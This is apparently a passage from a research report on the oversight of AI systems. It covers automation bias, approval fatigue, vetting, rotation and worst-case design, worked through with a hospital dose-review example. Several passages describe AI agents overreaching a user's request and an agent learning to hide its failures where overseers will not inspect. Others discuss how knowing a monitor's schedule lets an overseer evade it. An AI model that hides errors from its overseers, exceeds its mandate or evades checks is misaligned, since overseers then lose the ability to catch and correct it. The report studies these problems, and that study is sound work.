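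The AI Act names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU norm that names a cognitive bias. They find the duty weak because it asks only for awareness and falls on the provider. They list tiredness, workload, training, accountability for outcomes and the social environment at work among the causes of automation bias. A provider that controls the screen and the manual can't set a hospital's shifts. Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will treat a printed warning as enough. They argue for a stricter reading, in which the measures have to work and deployers share the duty through Article 26.

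Enforcement would still be hard. One bad approval rarely proves automation bias, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. A court would probably depend on psychologists to examine the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. A reviewer who gets eight seconds per recommendation would be an easy case, but most cases would be harder.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

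Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and published their first harmonised standard, on quality management, that October. The new regulation also softened a duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

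### Training and explanations

In 2022 Ben Green reviewed policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the functions those policies assign to them. They rely on algorithmic advice too much in some settings and too little in others, and they judge its accuracy badly. Green wanted public bodies to justify each use of an algorithm in writing and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. In later experiments, skill helped but protected people less than one might hope.

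In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20 percent of the time, and even the most experienced were right only about 46 percent of the time.

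Training people to use AI does not obviously fix this. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of such training. Some received sound diagnostic advice from a language model, and others received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The average diagnostic score was about 85 percent with the sound advice and 73 percent with the flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show how much the training helped, but the training clearly did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice.

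Overseers can miss faults even while they are looking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. They ran tests and inspected outputs throughout, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Telling such overseers to be vigilant would be useless, because they think they already are. They need to know which check reveals which fault. A hospital should therefore teach its reviewer to open the kidney results whenever she sees a blood thinner, and spend less time on the general dangers of automation.

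Explanations are a popular alternative to training, but the evidence for them is weak. In the word-puzzle experiment by Benk and Miller described earlier, an explanation shifted people's criterion toward acceptance without improving their sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a related result for AI overseers, from 4,551 judgments on compliance tasks in which the evidence against a wrong answer was always visible. Elaborate accounts of how someone had done the work did not make the models miss errors, but led some of them to confidently reject correct work. Like the people in the first experiment, the models did not get better at telling good work from bad.

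The subject of the information seems to matter more than the amount. The patient's kidney results, for example, would have let the uninformed reviewer reject the dose. A paragraph in which the dosing system justifies its own recommendation gives her nothing to check that recommendation against.

Better information takes away a corrupt reviewer's excuse, though it will not change what she wants. If the screen shows the patient's kidney results in red beside the dose and she approves the dose anyway, she cannot believably claim ignorance. A hospital that suspects favouritism therefore has a reason to fix the screen first, even if it expects no improvement in her work.

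### Approval fatigue

Developers often make AI agents ask permission before running a command or sending a message, and the requests can be very frequent. Approval fatigue is the tendency to grant these requests with less and less scrutiny. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation.

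The best field evidence comes from software. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made by 400 repeat reviewers. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell meanwhile, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Better agents are also an unlikely cause, because approval rose with each reviewer's experience and not with the passage of time. But the reviewers may have learned, correctly, that this code is usually fine, and only a count of the faults they approved could rule that out.

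People can remain active overseers as they gain experience with agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have replaced a kind of checking they did badly with one they did better.

If frequent requests cause the trouble, reducing them might help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested one way to do this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a second let a model review the actions. The remaining participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask"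 or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but about 60 percent of the overreaching actions went ahead under them, compared with 40 percent when people judged every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, because they faced so few requests. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot isolate a cause, but it suggests that people who face fewer requests will not necessarily judge each one better.

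Over a long shift, sending an overseer every action can still be worse than sending a selection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and in the model the safest share of actions to refer to her is below 100 percent. In an invented example, a reviewer catches 90 percent of the faults she sees when she reviews only the 50 riskiest doses of the day, and 40 percent when she reviews all 500. If the riskiest 50 contain 70 percent of the faults, she catches 63 percent of all faults from the short list and only 40 percent from the full one. At these catch rates, the short list is better only if the hospital can pick out risky doses well enough for the list to contain more than about 44 percent of the faults.

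Shorter lists do little about a corrupt reviewer, who will approve her favourite vendor's doses just as readily when she is rested.

### Overseers who lose their skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents also erodes the skills that oversight needs. They start from the loss of practice described earlier, which Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The operator loses skill just as the cases left for her become rare and difficult. Agents add to the problem because the overseer is usually also the user, who has to follow a long plan with many tools and intermediate results while trying to do her own work. She approves step after step, loses track of the situation, and gradually stops exercising the judgment she would need to object.

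A more reliable agent would not necessarily help. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that an agent that nearly always works can be harder to oversee than a poor one, because people grow complacent and its failures are harder to notice.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, training will favour agents that write confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, and users will then scrutinise even less. An agent that could predict what its overseer won't inspect might also learn to confine its failures to those parts of its work. An honest overseer's inattention would then help produce errors that vary with the opportunity to escape notice, which is this report's earlier definition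 of intent for an AI model.

The loop is a prediction from their position paper. There is more direct evidence for skill loss. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in about 28 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22 percent afterwards. The comparison was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop.

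Critics might answer that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Their reply is convincing about the size of the burden but less convincing about how long it will last, since the experienced Claude Code users may already be adapting.

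Most of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose address competence. They include regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, shared shifts, and having users record their own view before they see the agent's. Better interfaces can do only part of this. Faas, Langer and Baum (2026) followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, they also distinguish what interface design can support in such work from what it cannot.

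Other proposals from Mitchell and colleagues concern motives. They say that employers should drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, and that nobody should approve an agent's work if they benefit from its approval. The second rule is radical, because people who use an agent for their own work nearly always benefit when it is approved, and so could rarely approve it themselves.

They also suggest planting known errors and giving anyone who misses them a break, a change of task or retraining. Planted errors can also expose a favoured vendor, as described earlier, but a hospital that wants both uses has to be careful about the consequences of a miss, because a reviewer who loses money for missing a test has a reason to look for planted errors instead of real ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could turn this kind of monitoring into performance evaluation.

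### Vetting

Vetting means investigating a person before giving her the job, and in stricter systems for as long as she holds it. The US Department of Defense's Personnel Reliability Program vets people who handle nuclear weapons or control their use, and it screens for failures of both competence and intent. A background investigation covers loyalty, criminal conduct, debts and other sources of pressure. Medical and psychological checks cover alcohol, drugs and conditions that impair judgment, and officials must also judge the candidate able to do the technical work. Once she has the job, she, her supervisors and her colleagues must report any worrying change in her. An official can suspend her from nuclear duties because a medicine makes her drowsy, without implying that she has done anything wrong.

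Blameless suspension is probably the part of the programme most worth copying. A reviewer who can step aside for a day without harming her career has little reason to hide her exhaustion.

Screening for intent is much less precise than screening for drowsiness. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 candidates would secretly favour a vendor, as in the earlier example, and that an investigation flags 60 percent of them along with 10 percent of the honest ones. The hospital would turn away 30 corrupt candidates and 95 honest ones, leaving 20 corrupt candidates among the remaining 875. The corrupt share would fall from 5 percent to 2.3 percent. That reduction may justify rejecting so many honest candidates for work with nuclear weapons, but it may not at a hospital short of pharmacists.

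An investigation also covers mostly the past. It can find a debt, but it can't find a job offer that will come next year or a threat that nobody has made yet. A sincere ideologue with a clean record may pass easily.

Testing people's competence can give them a reason to be dishonest. In 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that dozens of missile launch officers at a base in Montana had cheated on a routine proficiency test or known about the cheating. The Air Force secretary said they could have passed honestly but felt driven to score 100 percent because commanders used the scores to decide promotions.

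### Conflicts of interest and rotation

Vetting is meant to select people who will resist temptation, while rules on conflicts of interest, such as the ban on supplier bonuses, remove the temptation. These rules don't stop someone driven by ideology, and they can exclude the people who know a system best, since many of them learned it while working for the company that makes it.

Rotation limits how long anyone oversees the same party. The EU generally makes listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, with possible extensions, and the United States makes the partner who leads an audit hand over after five years. In 2014 Lennox, Wu and Zhang found some support for changing partners, using Chinese data on the corrections that auditors required in clients' accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner's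 extra corrections are more revealing, because he is unlikely to have become much more skilled in a year but knew that someone else would soon read his files.

The main drawback of rotation is lost knowledge. In 2004 Carcello and Nagy compared US companies that had committed accounting fraud with similar companies that had not, and found fraud more likely in the first three years of an auditor's tenure. They found no sign that long tenure made it more likely. In a 2003 study by the General Accounting Office, large audit firms expected mandatory rotation to raise the cost of a first-year audit by more than 20 percent. Companies with something to hide may change auditors by choice, which would link new auditors with fraud even if their inexperience did no harm. The cost estimate may be too high, because audit firms have an interest in keeping their clients.

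*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) gives a reason to expect a similar drawback in AI oversight. It argues that professionals' expertise depends on their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect, so they cannot simply take it from one setting to another. Rotation ends some of those relationships. A reviewer who phones the supplier whenever she is in doubt is at risk of capture, but she also learns the system's quirks from those calls.

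Mitchell and colleagues recommend protecting people's competence by rotating them between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, to keep them alert and in practice. Giving an auditor new clients every few years is also rotation, but it protects his independence and reduces his expertise. Anyone who writes "rotation of overseers" into a policy should say which kind they want.

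### Publishing an overseer's decisions

Publishing an overseer's decisions exposes favouritism and lets others correct mistakes, but it can also make the decisions worse. In 2005 the economist Andrea Prat showed how this can happen when an expert wants to appear able. The principal she works for gets better decisions by learning about their consequences. If the principal sees only her actions, the decisions may get worse, because she has a reason to ignore what she knows and do what people expect of an able expert.

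Suppose, as in the signal detection examples, that a weak reviewer has a d′ of 1 and a strong one a d′ of 2, both with a criterion of 0, and that one dose in ten is faulty. The weak reviewer blocks about 35 percent of all doses, mostly through false alarms, and the strong one about 23 percent. A manager thinks a particular reviewer is equally likely to be weak or strong, and sees only her decisions. A block lowers the probability that the reviewer is strong to 40 percent, and an approval raises it to 54 percent. If the reviewer cares more about her reputation than about her patients, she will approve everything, including doses she can see are dangerous. The manager will then learn nothing about her skill, because weak and strong reviewers will behave alike.

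Suppose the manager also finds out whether each dose was faulty. A correct decision raises the manager's estimate of the probability that she is strong to 55 percent, and a wrong one lowers it to 34 percent. Her best policy is then to block whenever she thinks a fault is more likely than not, so she uses her knowledge again. This policy is still too lenient, because at the harms assumed earlier she should block once the chance of a fault reaches about 5 percent. The hospital can correct this by counting a missed fault more heavily than a false alarm.

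A hospital that wants to judge a reviewer's skill should look at what happened to the patients, and relying on a list of approvals alone may do harm. It still needs the list to check whether the reviewer favours a vendor. It could give the list to an auditor who examines patterns over many cases and leave individual approvals out of the reviewer's appraisal.

| Measure | Competence | Intent |
|---|---|---|
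| Training in specific checks | Improves it | Little effect; may show a corrupt overseer what others miss |
| More evidence about the case | Improves it | No effect, but removes the excuse of ignorance |
| Explanations by the system | Doubtful; may only shift the criterion | No effect |
| Fewer cases, breaks, unaided practice | Preserves it | Little effect |
| Vetting | Screens out unfit people | Screens out some bad risks, misses later pressures |
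| Conflict-of-interest rules | May exclude experts | Remove incentives, miss ideologues |
| Rotation to new clients | Lowers it at first | Reduces capture |
| Publishing decisions without outcomes | May stop people using it | Exposes favouritism but rewards conformity |

### Distrust built into institutions

Before his work with Ruschemeier, Laux applied the distinction between competence and incentives to whole institutions. He drew on a tradition in democratic theory that designs rules on the assumption that officials may fail, so that citizens can reasonably trust the result. He also separated overseers by when they act. First-degree overseers, like the hospital's reviewer, can change a decision while it is being made. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal boards, can only correct it afterwards. Either kind may lack competence or have bad incentives, which gives four problems.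 The examples in this table come from the hospital.

| | Lack of competence | Bad incentives |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree overseer | A reviewer who cannot judge the dose | A reviewer on a supplier's bonus |
| Second-degree overseer | An auditor who lacks the statistics to find a biased error rate | An auditor who wants repeat business |

Laux proposed six principles. Justification requires an institution to show, preferably by experiment, that its oversight works. Periodical mandates end an auditor's appointment after a fixed time. Collective decisions put several people in charge of a judgment. Limited competence, in the legal sense of official powers, keeps any one institution from taking over all the checking. Justiciability and accountability let people challenge decisions and may make overseers liable for them. Transparency covers how the oversight works, how well it performs, and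 whether a human is really involved.

In his assessment, every principle that applies to an overseer helps against bad incentives, though periodical mandates and limited powers apply only to second-degree overseers. The effects on competence are less certain, which makes sense because a rule can abolish a bonus immediately but cannot supply knowledge. Justification helps because it requires proof of ability, and accountability and transparency should help too. But a group may amplify its members' errors instead of correcting them, and dividing powers improves skill only if the rival institutions compete on skill. Periodical mandates may do harm because auditors need time to gain experience.

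These effects are predicted from theory, and Laux says that how incentives affect overseers needs further research. Prat's result gives reason to doubt even incentives, because publishing an overseer's decisions can itself create a bad incentive.

Laux also counts lack of time, tiredness and boredom as incentive problems, along with money and self-interest. Under the remedy test, lack of time and tiredness are mostly competence problems. His later paper with Ruschemeier supports this classification, since it lists tiredness among the causes of automation bias, which it describes as primarily a matter of attention.

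Treating tiredness as a competence problem instead of an incentive problem changes what his result means. If it is an incentive problem, the claim that every applicable principle helps with incentives is too strong. The threat of a lawsuit or the publication of her decisions does little to help a reviewer in the eleventh hour of her shift, and a colleague on the same shift will be tired too. If tiredness is a competence problem, the claim about incentives is easier to believe, because it then concerns money, ambition and pressure. But the principles look weaker on competence, where their benefit was already uncertain. Justification is the most likely to help, since a proper test would show that reviewers miss more faults late in a shift. The hospital would still have to shorten the shifts, which none of the six principles requires.

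Boredom is harder to classify because it can be a failure of competence or of intent. A bored reviewer may be unable to concentrate on the screen, and then she needs different work or a break. But she may also have decided that an easy afternoon matters more than the next patient, and the prospect of answering for a death could change her mind. Laux's classification therefore holds for at least some boredom.

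## The argument for assuming bad motives in every overseer

A designer could skip the diagnosis altogether and build every safeguard for the worst overseer who might turn up. The case for doing so is short:

1. An ill-intentioned overseer can do anything a mistaken one can.
2. So a safeguard that holds against ill intent also holds against mistakes.
3. The designer often cannot tell which kind of overseer is in post.
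4. So the designer should plan for bad motives.

A hospital that accepted this argument would treat every dose reviewer as though a vendor were paying her. It would never need to ask why a reviewer had let a bad dose through, because its safeguards would already cover the worst possible motive.

### Hume's knaves and Madison's angels

The argument is much older than AI. In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the philosopher David Hume reported a maxim among political writers that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" who pursues only his private interest. The designer must then arrange things so that the knave's greed and ambition lead him to serve the public. Otherwise, the political writers held, people have no security except the goodwill of their rulers, which is no security at all.

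Hume accepted the maxim but did not believe that everyone was a knave. He found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" and "false in fact", and he gave two main explanations. Honour restrains people in private life, but a party approves of whatever serves it, and its members soon learn to despise complaints from the other side. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if self-interest moves only the majority, the whole body acts as if none of its members cared about the public.

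Hume's two reasons support the worst-case assumption better for a committee or a government than for a single reviewer, because both concern groups. If five of the nine members of a safety board take a supplier's money, the supplier wins every vote, even if the other four members are honest. A reviewer who works alone has no majority to outvote her and may have no party to applaud her.

According to the National Constitution Center, Alexander Hamilton took the maxim straight from Hume's essay. The best-known American version is James Madison's, published in February 1788 and reprinted in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Federalist 51* (2023). Madison wrote that if men were angels they would need no government, and that if angels governed them the government would need no controls. Elections were the main control on rulers, he wrote, but experience had taught people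 the need for "auxiliary precautions". He proposed giving each official a personal stake in defending the powers of his office against the others, so that rival interests would make up for "the defect of better motives". As described earlier, in *The Federalist 57* he also wanted voters to choose wise and virtuous rulers.

Hume's knave cares only about his own gain, so he is just one kind of bad overseer. The ideologue who withholds treatment from patients over eighty is not a knave in this sense, and adjusting her pay or threatening her job might have no effect on her. A designer who wants protection from every bad motive has to assume worse motives than Hume did.

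### Faults that a knave would avoid

Premise 1 is true of single acts, since a corrupt reviewer could approve any dose that a confused one approves. But the two are likely to commit different faults. A corrupt reviewer has no reason to approve a dangerous dose from a vendor she does not favour, or one that somebody will trace to her within the hour. A confused reviewer approves both.

That difference weakens premise 2, because some safeguards work by changing what an overseer wants to do. An infusion pump with a maximum dose limits the harm from both reviewers, but the threat of dismissal deters only a reviewer who knows she is doing wrong. The uninformed reviewer believes the dose is safe, so she expects no punishment and approves it. Hume and Madison both relied mainly on self-interest, and their method would not prevent her mistakes.

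A more serious problem for Premise 2 is that some safeguards can reduce an honest overseer's skill. If the hospital keeps the vendor's name secret from the reviewer, she can't favour that vendor, but she also can't use her knowledge that its system tends to misread kidney results. A fixed checklist leaves less room for bribery, but it also makes it harder to act on a danger that isn't on the list. Selecting for loyalty can also reduce skill if the hospital turns away the most able candidates because it considers them a risk.

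### Dictators, deputies and armies

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled selection for loyalty in a 2011 paper on dictators and their viziers, or chief deputies. In the model, a dictator faces possible plots, and his deputy can stay loyal or change sides. An able deputy is better than a dull one at judging which plotters are dangerous, so he is a better guard, but he can also better judge when betrayal is likely to succeed.

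Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that half of all plots are strong and succeed 90 percent of the time if the deputy joins, while the other half are weak and succeed 10 percent of the time. The dictator executes anyone who joins a failed plot, so a deputy joins only if he thinks the chance of success is above 60 percent. The dull deputy can't tell strong plots from weak ones, so he puts the chance at 50 percent every time and stays loyal. The able deputy can tell, and he joins every strong plot. The two have the same motives, and the dull one is safer for the dictator only because he can't recognize the plots that are likely to succeed.

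Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak ones, choose loyal but mediocre deputies over competent ones. They can't easily buy a competent deputy's loyalty, because he has to trust the dictator to pay a promised reward, and he need not fear punishment if the dictator won't survive to impose it. Courts enforce a hospital's contracts, and the hospital will probably still exist next year, so it should be able to hire competent people with less fear.

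In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), Sonin called this a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes a later model, developed with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, that qualifies the result. It assumes that the threat comes from the deputy, who may try to take the ruler's place. Rulers in this model generally pick deputies who are neither too incompetent nor too competent, as Stalin did with Molotov. A very inept ruler may go without a deputy, while a very able one, such as Atatürk, can risk having an able deputy. If principals and overseers are at all like rulers and deputies, a principal who understands an AI system poorly has the greatest need of a skilled overseer and the most reason to fear one.

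The best evidence of the harm such distrust does comes from armies. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined regimes that try to prevent coups by promoting officers for loyalty, restricting training, keeping decisions at the top and limiting communication between units. These practices make it harder for officers to overthrow the government, but also to fight a foreign army.

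Talmadge compared North with South Vietnam, and Iraq with Iran during their war of 1980 to 1988. Iraq is especially useful because its practices changed. For years Saddam Hussein's army performed poorly despite good equipment. After serious defeats in 1986, he relaxed the controls on some units, allowing more promotion on merit, harder training and more freedom for commanders. In 1988 those units fought far better. The country, the ruler and the enemy were the same, so the change in organisation is a plausible cause. But by 1988 Iran was also exhausted, and Iraq was making heavy use of chemical weapons.

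Preventing coups may still have been the right policy for Saddam, who probably had more to fear from his generals than from losing territory, but Iraqi soldiers suffered for it. Whether a safeguard is worth the skill it destroys therefore depends on who the principal is.

### The hidden costs of control

A safeguard can also lower an overseer's effort without affecting her skill. In 2006 the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this with a two-player game in which an "agent" started with 120 points and a "principal" with none. The principal chose whether to leave the agent free or to impose a minimum transfer, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions of the game. The agent then decided how many points to give up, and the principal received double that number. Each agent stated in advance what he would give in either case.

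On Hume's assumption that everyone is a knave, a principal should always impose the minimum, because a knave would give exactly that amount if required to and nothing without a minimum, but the agents behaved differently.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when free | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

The minimum forced selfish agents to give something, but many of the others gave less than they would have given freely. With a minimum of 5, the loss from these other agents was much larger than the gain from the selfish ones, and with a minimum of 20 the two nearly cancelled out. Weak control was therefore the worst choice, since it offended the generous agents and got very little out of the selfish ones. Agents also reacted less badly when the rules of the game set the minimum instead of the principal.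 A hospital might likewise lose less goodwill if a law requires it to watch all reviewers than if a manager decides to watch one of them.

In 2012, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner ran four replications of the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 students. They largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist, but found that they were usually too small to outweigh the benefits of control. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed".

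Evidence from outside the laboratory is divided too. Landry, Lange and colleagues, in *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little evidence that control has hidden costs. A field experiment with 693 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, did find such costs. The workers extracted details from 20 pictures of lacrosse matches and could skip any picture by declaring it unreadable. For a second set of 20, some were told they would lose their pay if they skipped more than eight. The experimenters deliberately chose a nearly useless control, which a lazy worker could evade by typing nonsense, so that they could measure its harmful effects with little offsetting benefit.

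Correct work fell by 5.5 percent on average. It fell by 8.7 percent among the half of workers who had spent more time on the first set, when nobody was checking, while the less motivated half did not reduce their work. It fell by 20.5 percent on the hardest third of the pictures and did not fall significantly on the easiest third. If reviewers react in the same way, a hospital will lose effort mainly from its most conscientious people and on its most difficult doses, and a modest fall in the average would hide this.

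None of these studies involved people who oversee AI, and other research has found that monitoring reduces theft by employees. So it is uncertain how much harm distrust would do in a hospital, and even less certain with an AI overseer, which may have nothing like a worker's resentment. But an AI model needs the patient's chart as much as a human reviewer does, and a hospital that withheld it out of distrust would make either of them worse at the job.

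### Sanctions in reserve

The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed in the 1990s that institutions should be designed first for people who are reasonably willing to comply. Tena-Sánchez (2011) describes the proposal in detail in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance*. A "deviant-centred" strategy sets rewards and punishments strong enough to influence even the most selfish person, while a "complier-centred" strategy assumes that most people will cooperate but that anyone can be corrupted.

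Pettit objects that the deviant-centred strategy's strong sanctions can change how decent people think. Someone reading in a library does not normally consider whether they could steal the book and get away with it. Heavy penalties can prompt that thought, and they also suggest that others must be cheating. An employee who has to watch the clock under threat of punishment becomes more aware of ways to shirk unseen. Harsh penalties may also deter conscientious people from taking a job, while very large rewards attract unscrupulous ones.

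Pettit would therefore begin with screening. A court can exclude a juror who has an interest in the case without implying that the juror would have acted on it. Screening can also add people or options, such as expert advice or a channel for complaints. Next, Pettit would use mild sanctions that do not treat anyone as a villain, and only then harsh ones for people who repeatedly behave like villains. For this last part he drew on the "enforcement pyramid" of Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and can go as far as withdrawing a company's licence, but moves up a level only after exhausting the one below.

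In the hospital, this would mean barring anyone with shares in a vendor from reviewing that vendor's doses, giving the other reviewers friendly reports on their misses, and dismissing only those who ignored several warnings. That seems a sensible way to treat small, visible and repeated faults. But a regulator can climb the pyramid only after noticing an offence. A corrupt reviewer whose approvals look like honest mistakes could receive nothing more than friendly reports for years. And if her first betrayal could kill a hundred patients, the hospital can't wait for a second betrayal before taking stronger measures.

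Tena-Sánchez argues that selfish calculation will never produce more compliance than decent motivation, however effective the sanctions, because people nearly always have some chance to cheat unseen. This is a good reason to avoid damaging an honest reviewer's motives, but doing so does not protect against a reviewer who has no such motives.

Brian Kogelmann's *In defense of knavish constitutions* rejects the idea that rules written for knaves turn people into knaves. It argues that politics makes people knavish under any constitution, and that people develop virtue better with constraints than without them. Part of Pettit's own reasoning can support this view. If people cheat more when they believe others are cheating, a safeguard that visibly stops the cheats should help keep everyone else honest.

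### How much malice justifies the cost

Defenders of the worst-case assumption can accept that most overseers are honest. They can still argue that a few dishonest acts can do great harm, so the rare overseer who causes most of the loss matters more than the average one.

Whether that is enough to justify a safeguard depends on the numbers. Suppose the hospital can choose between two designs. In the open design, the reviewer sees the whole record, including the vendor's name, talks to the supplier's engineers and uses her own judgment. An honest reviewer makes 40 mistakes a year, each causing 10 units of harm, for a total of 400. A disloyal one causes 10,000 units. In the guarded design, the reviewer works from a checklist, is not told the vendor's name and may not speak to the supplier. An honest reviewer now makes 60 mistakes, which cause 600 units of harm, but a disloyal one can cause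 only 2,000.

If q is the probability that the reviewer is disloyal, the expected yearly losses are

open design: 400(1 − q) + 10,000q

guarded design: 600(1 − q) + 2,000q

The guarded design costs 200 more if she is honest and saves 8,000 if she is not. It is therefore better when

q / (1 − q) > 200 / 8,000

which means odds of disloyalty above 1 to 40, or a probability of about 2.4 percent.

| Probability of disloyalty | Loss in open design | Loss in guarded design |
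|---|---|---|
| 1% | 496 | 614 |
| 2.4% (1 in 41) | 634 | 634 |
| 5% | 880 | 670 |
| 10% | 1,360 | 740 |

At 5 percent, disloyal reviewers cause 57 percent of the expected loss in the open design, as the defenders suppose, and the guarded design is clearly better. But the share of the loss that malice causes does not determine whether the guards are worth having. At 3 percent, malice causes less than half of the loss and the guards are still worth having. If a disloyal reviewer could still do 8,000 units of harm under the guarded design, the guards would not be worth having even at 5 percent, because they would raise the expected loss from 880 to 970.

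The hidden costs of control can also change the answer. If resentment raised an honest reviewer's losses in the guarded design from 600 to 800, the threshold would rise to about 4.8 percent, and the two designs would be almost equal when 5 percent of reviewers are disloyal. Pettit's other worry, that guards turn honest people into knaves, matters less here because the guarded design also limits what the new knaves can do. If 5 percent of reviewers were disloyal at first, the guarded design would have to raise that share to 20 percent before it lost its advantage.

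The example also shows what is wrong with the step from premise 3 to the conclusion. The hospital can choose a design without knowing whether this reviewer is loyal. It only needs to know whether the odds of disloyalty are above or below 1 to 40, and it can estimate those odds from past cases or from planted test doses. If it thinks 1 percent and 5 percent are equally likely, it should use the average, 3 percent, and choose the guards. If the average is 2 percent, it should choose the open design, even though it still can't tell the honest reviewers from the others.

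For some overseers, the chance of disloyalty that justifies guards is so low that the worst-case argument is practically correct. If a disloyal official could cause a million units of harm in the open design and 200,000 in the guarded one, and honest mistakes did the same harm as in the earlier example, guards would be worthwhile at odds of disloyalty of 1 to 4,000. Few employers could be sure that anyone's odds were lower than that. But honest mistakes in such a post might be just as catastrophic, and a guard that makes them more frequent could then do more harm than it prevents.

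Some safeguards don't take away any skill, so they satisfy premise 2 without any calculation. A ban on bonuses from suppliers doesn't reduce what the reviewer knows. Secret test doses don't impair her judgment either, as long as she doesn't take them as an insult. A hospital loses little by adopting such measures for everyone, and can do the calculation only for safeguards that hide information, remove discretion or exclude able people.

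### A hostile overseer treated as an ignorant one

The opposite mistake is to treat a disloyal overseer as if she only needed help. Suppose the hospital notices that a reviewer keeps approving faulty doses from one vendor, and concludes that she is overworked and poorly informed. It gives her a summary of the faults her colleagues have caught. It also tells her which doses a pharmacist will recheck, so that she can spend her time on the rest.

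If the pharmacist rechecks a random half of the doses and the reviewer doesn't know which half, each faulty dose the reviewer passes has a 50 percent chance of being found. If she passes four, all of them will go unnoticed only one time in sixteen. Once she has the recheck schedule, she can block every faulty dose the pharmacist would have found and pass the others without risk. Her record will also improve, because the hospital counts only the faults it finds, and her manager may conclude that the schedule helped her do her job.

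The spy Robert Hanssen did something similar at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), although his superiors thought he was loyal rather than ignorant. In the late 1980s they had him study possible Soviet penetration of the bureau, which in effect meant looking for himself, and he passed the study to Moscow. He later searched the FBI's computerised case files for signs that anyone was investigating him. The bureau did not arrest him until 2001.

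Delay adds to the harm. With the figures above, a disloyal reviewer in the open design causes 2,500 units of harm during a three-month retraining course, more than an honest one causes in six years.

A hospital that doesn't know which of its reviewers are honest should show all of them the patient's kidney results but withhold the recheck schedule. The kidney results are very useful to an honest reviewer and add little to what a corrupt one can do. The schedule would save an honest reviewer some time, but a corrupt one could use it to see exactly where to cheat.

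## Several overseers, independent mistakes and collusion

A pharmacist who rechecks some of the reviewer's doses is a second overseer, and a hospital that does not fully trust either could add a third. Extra overseers can catch honest mistakes, and a dishonest vendor has to bribe more people. But they help much less if they all make mistakes on the same doses, and a single corrupt overseer can control the result under some rules for combining their decisions.

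### Majority votes

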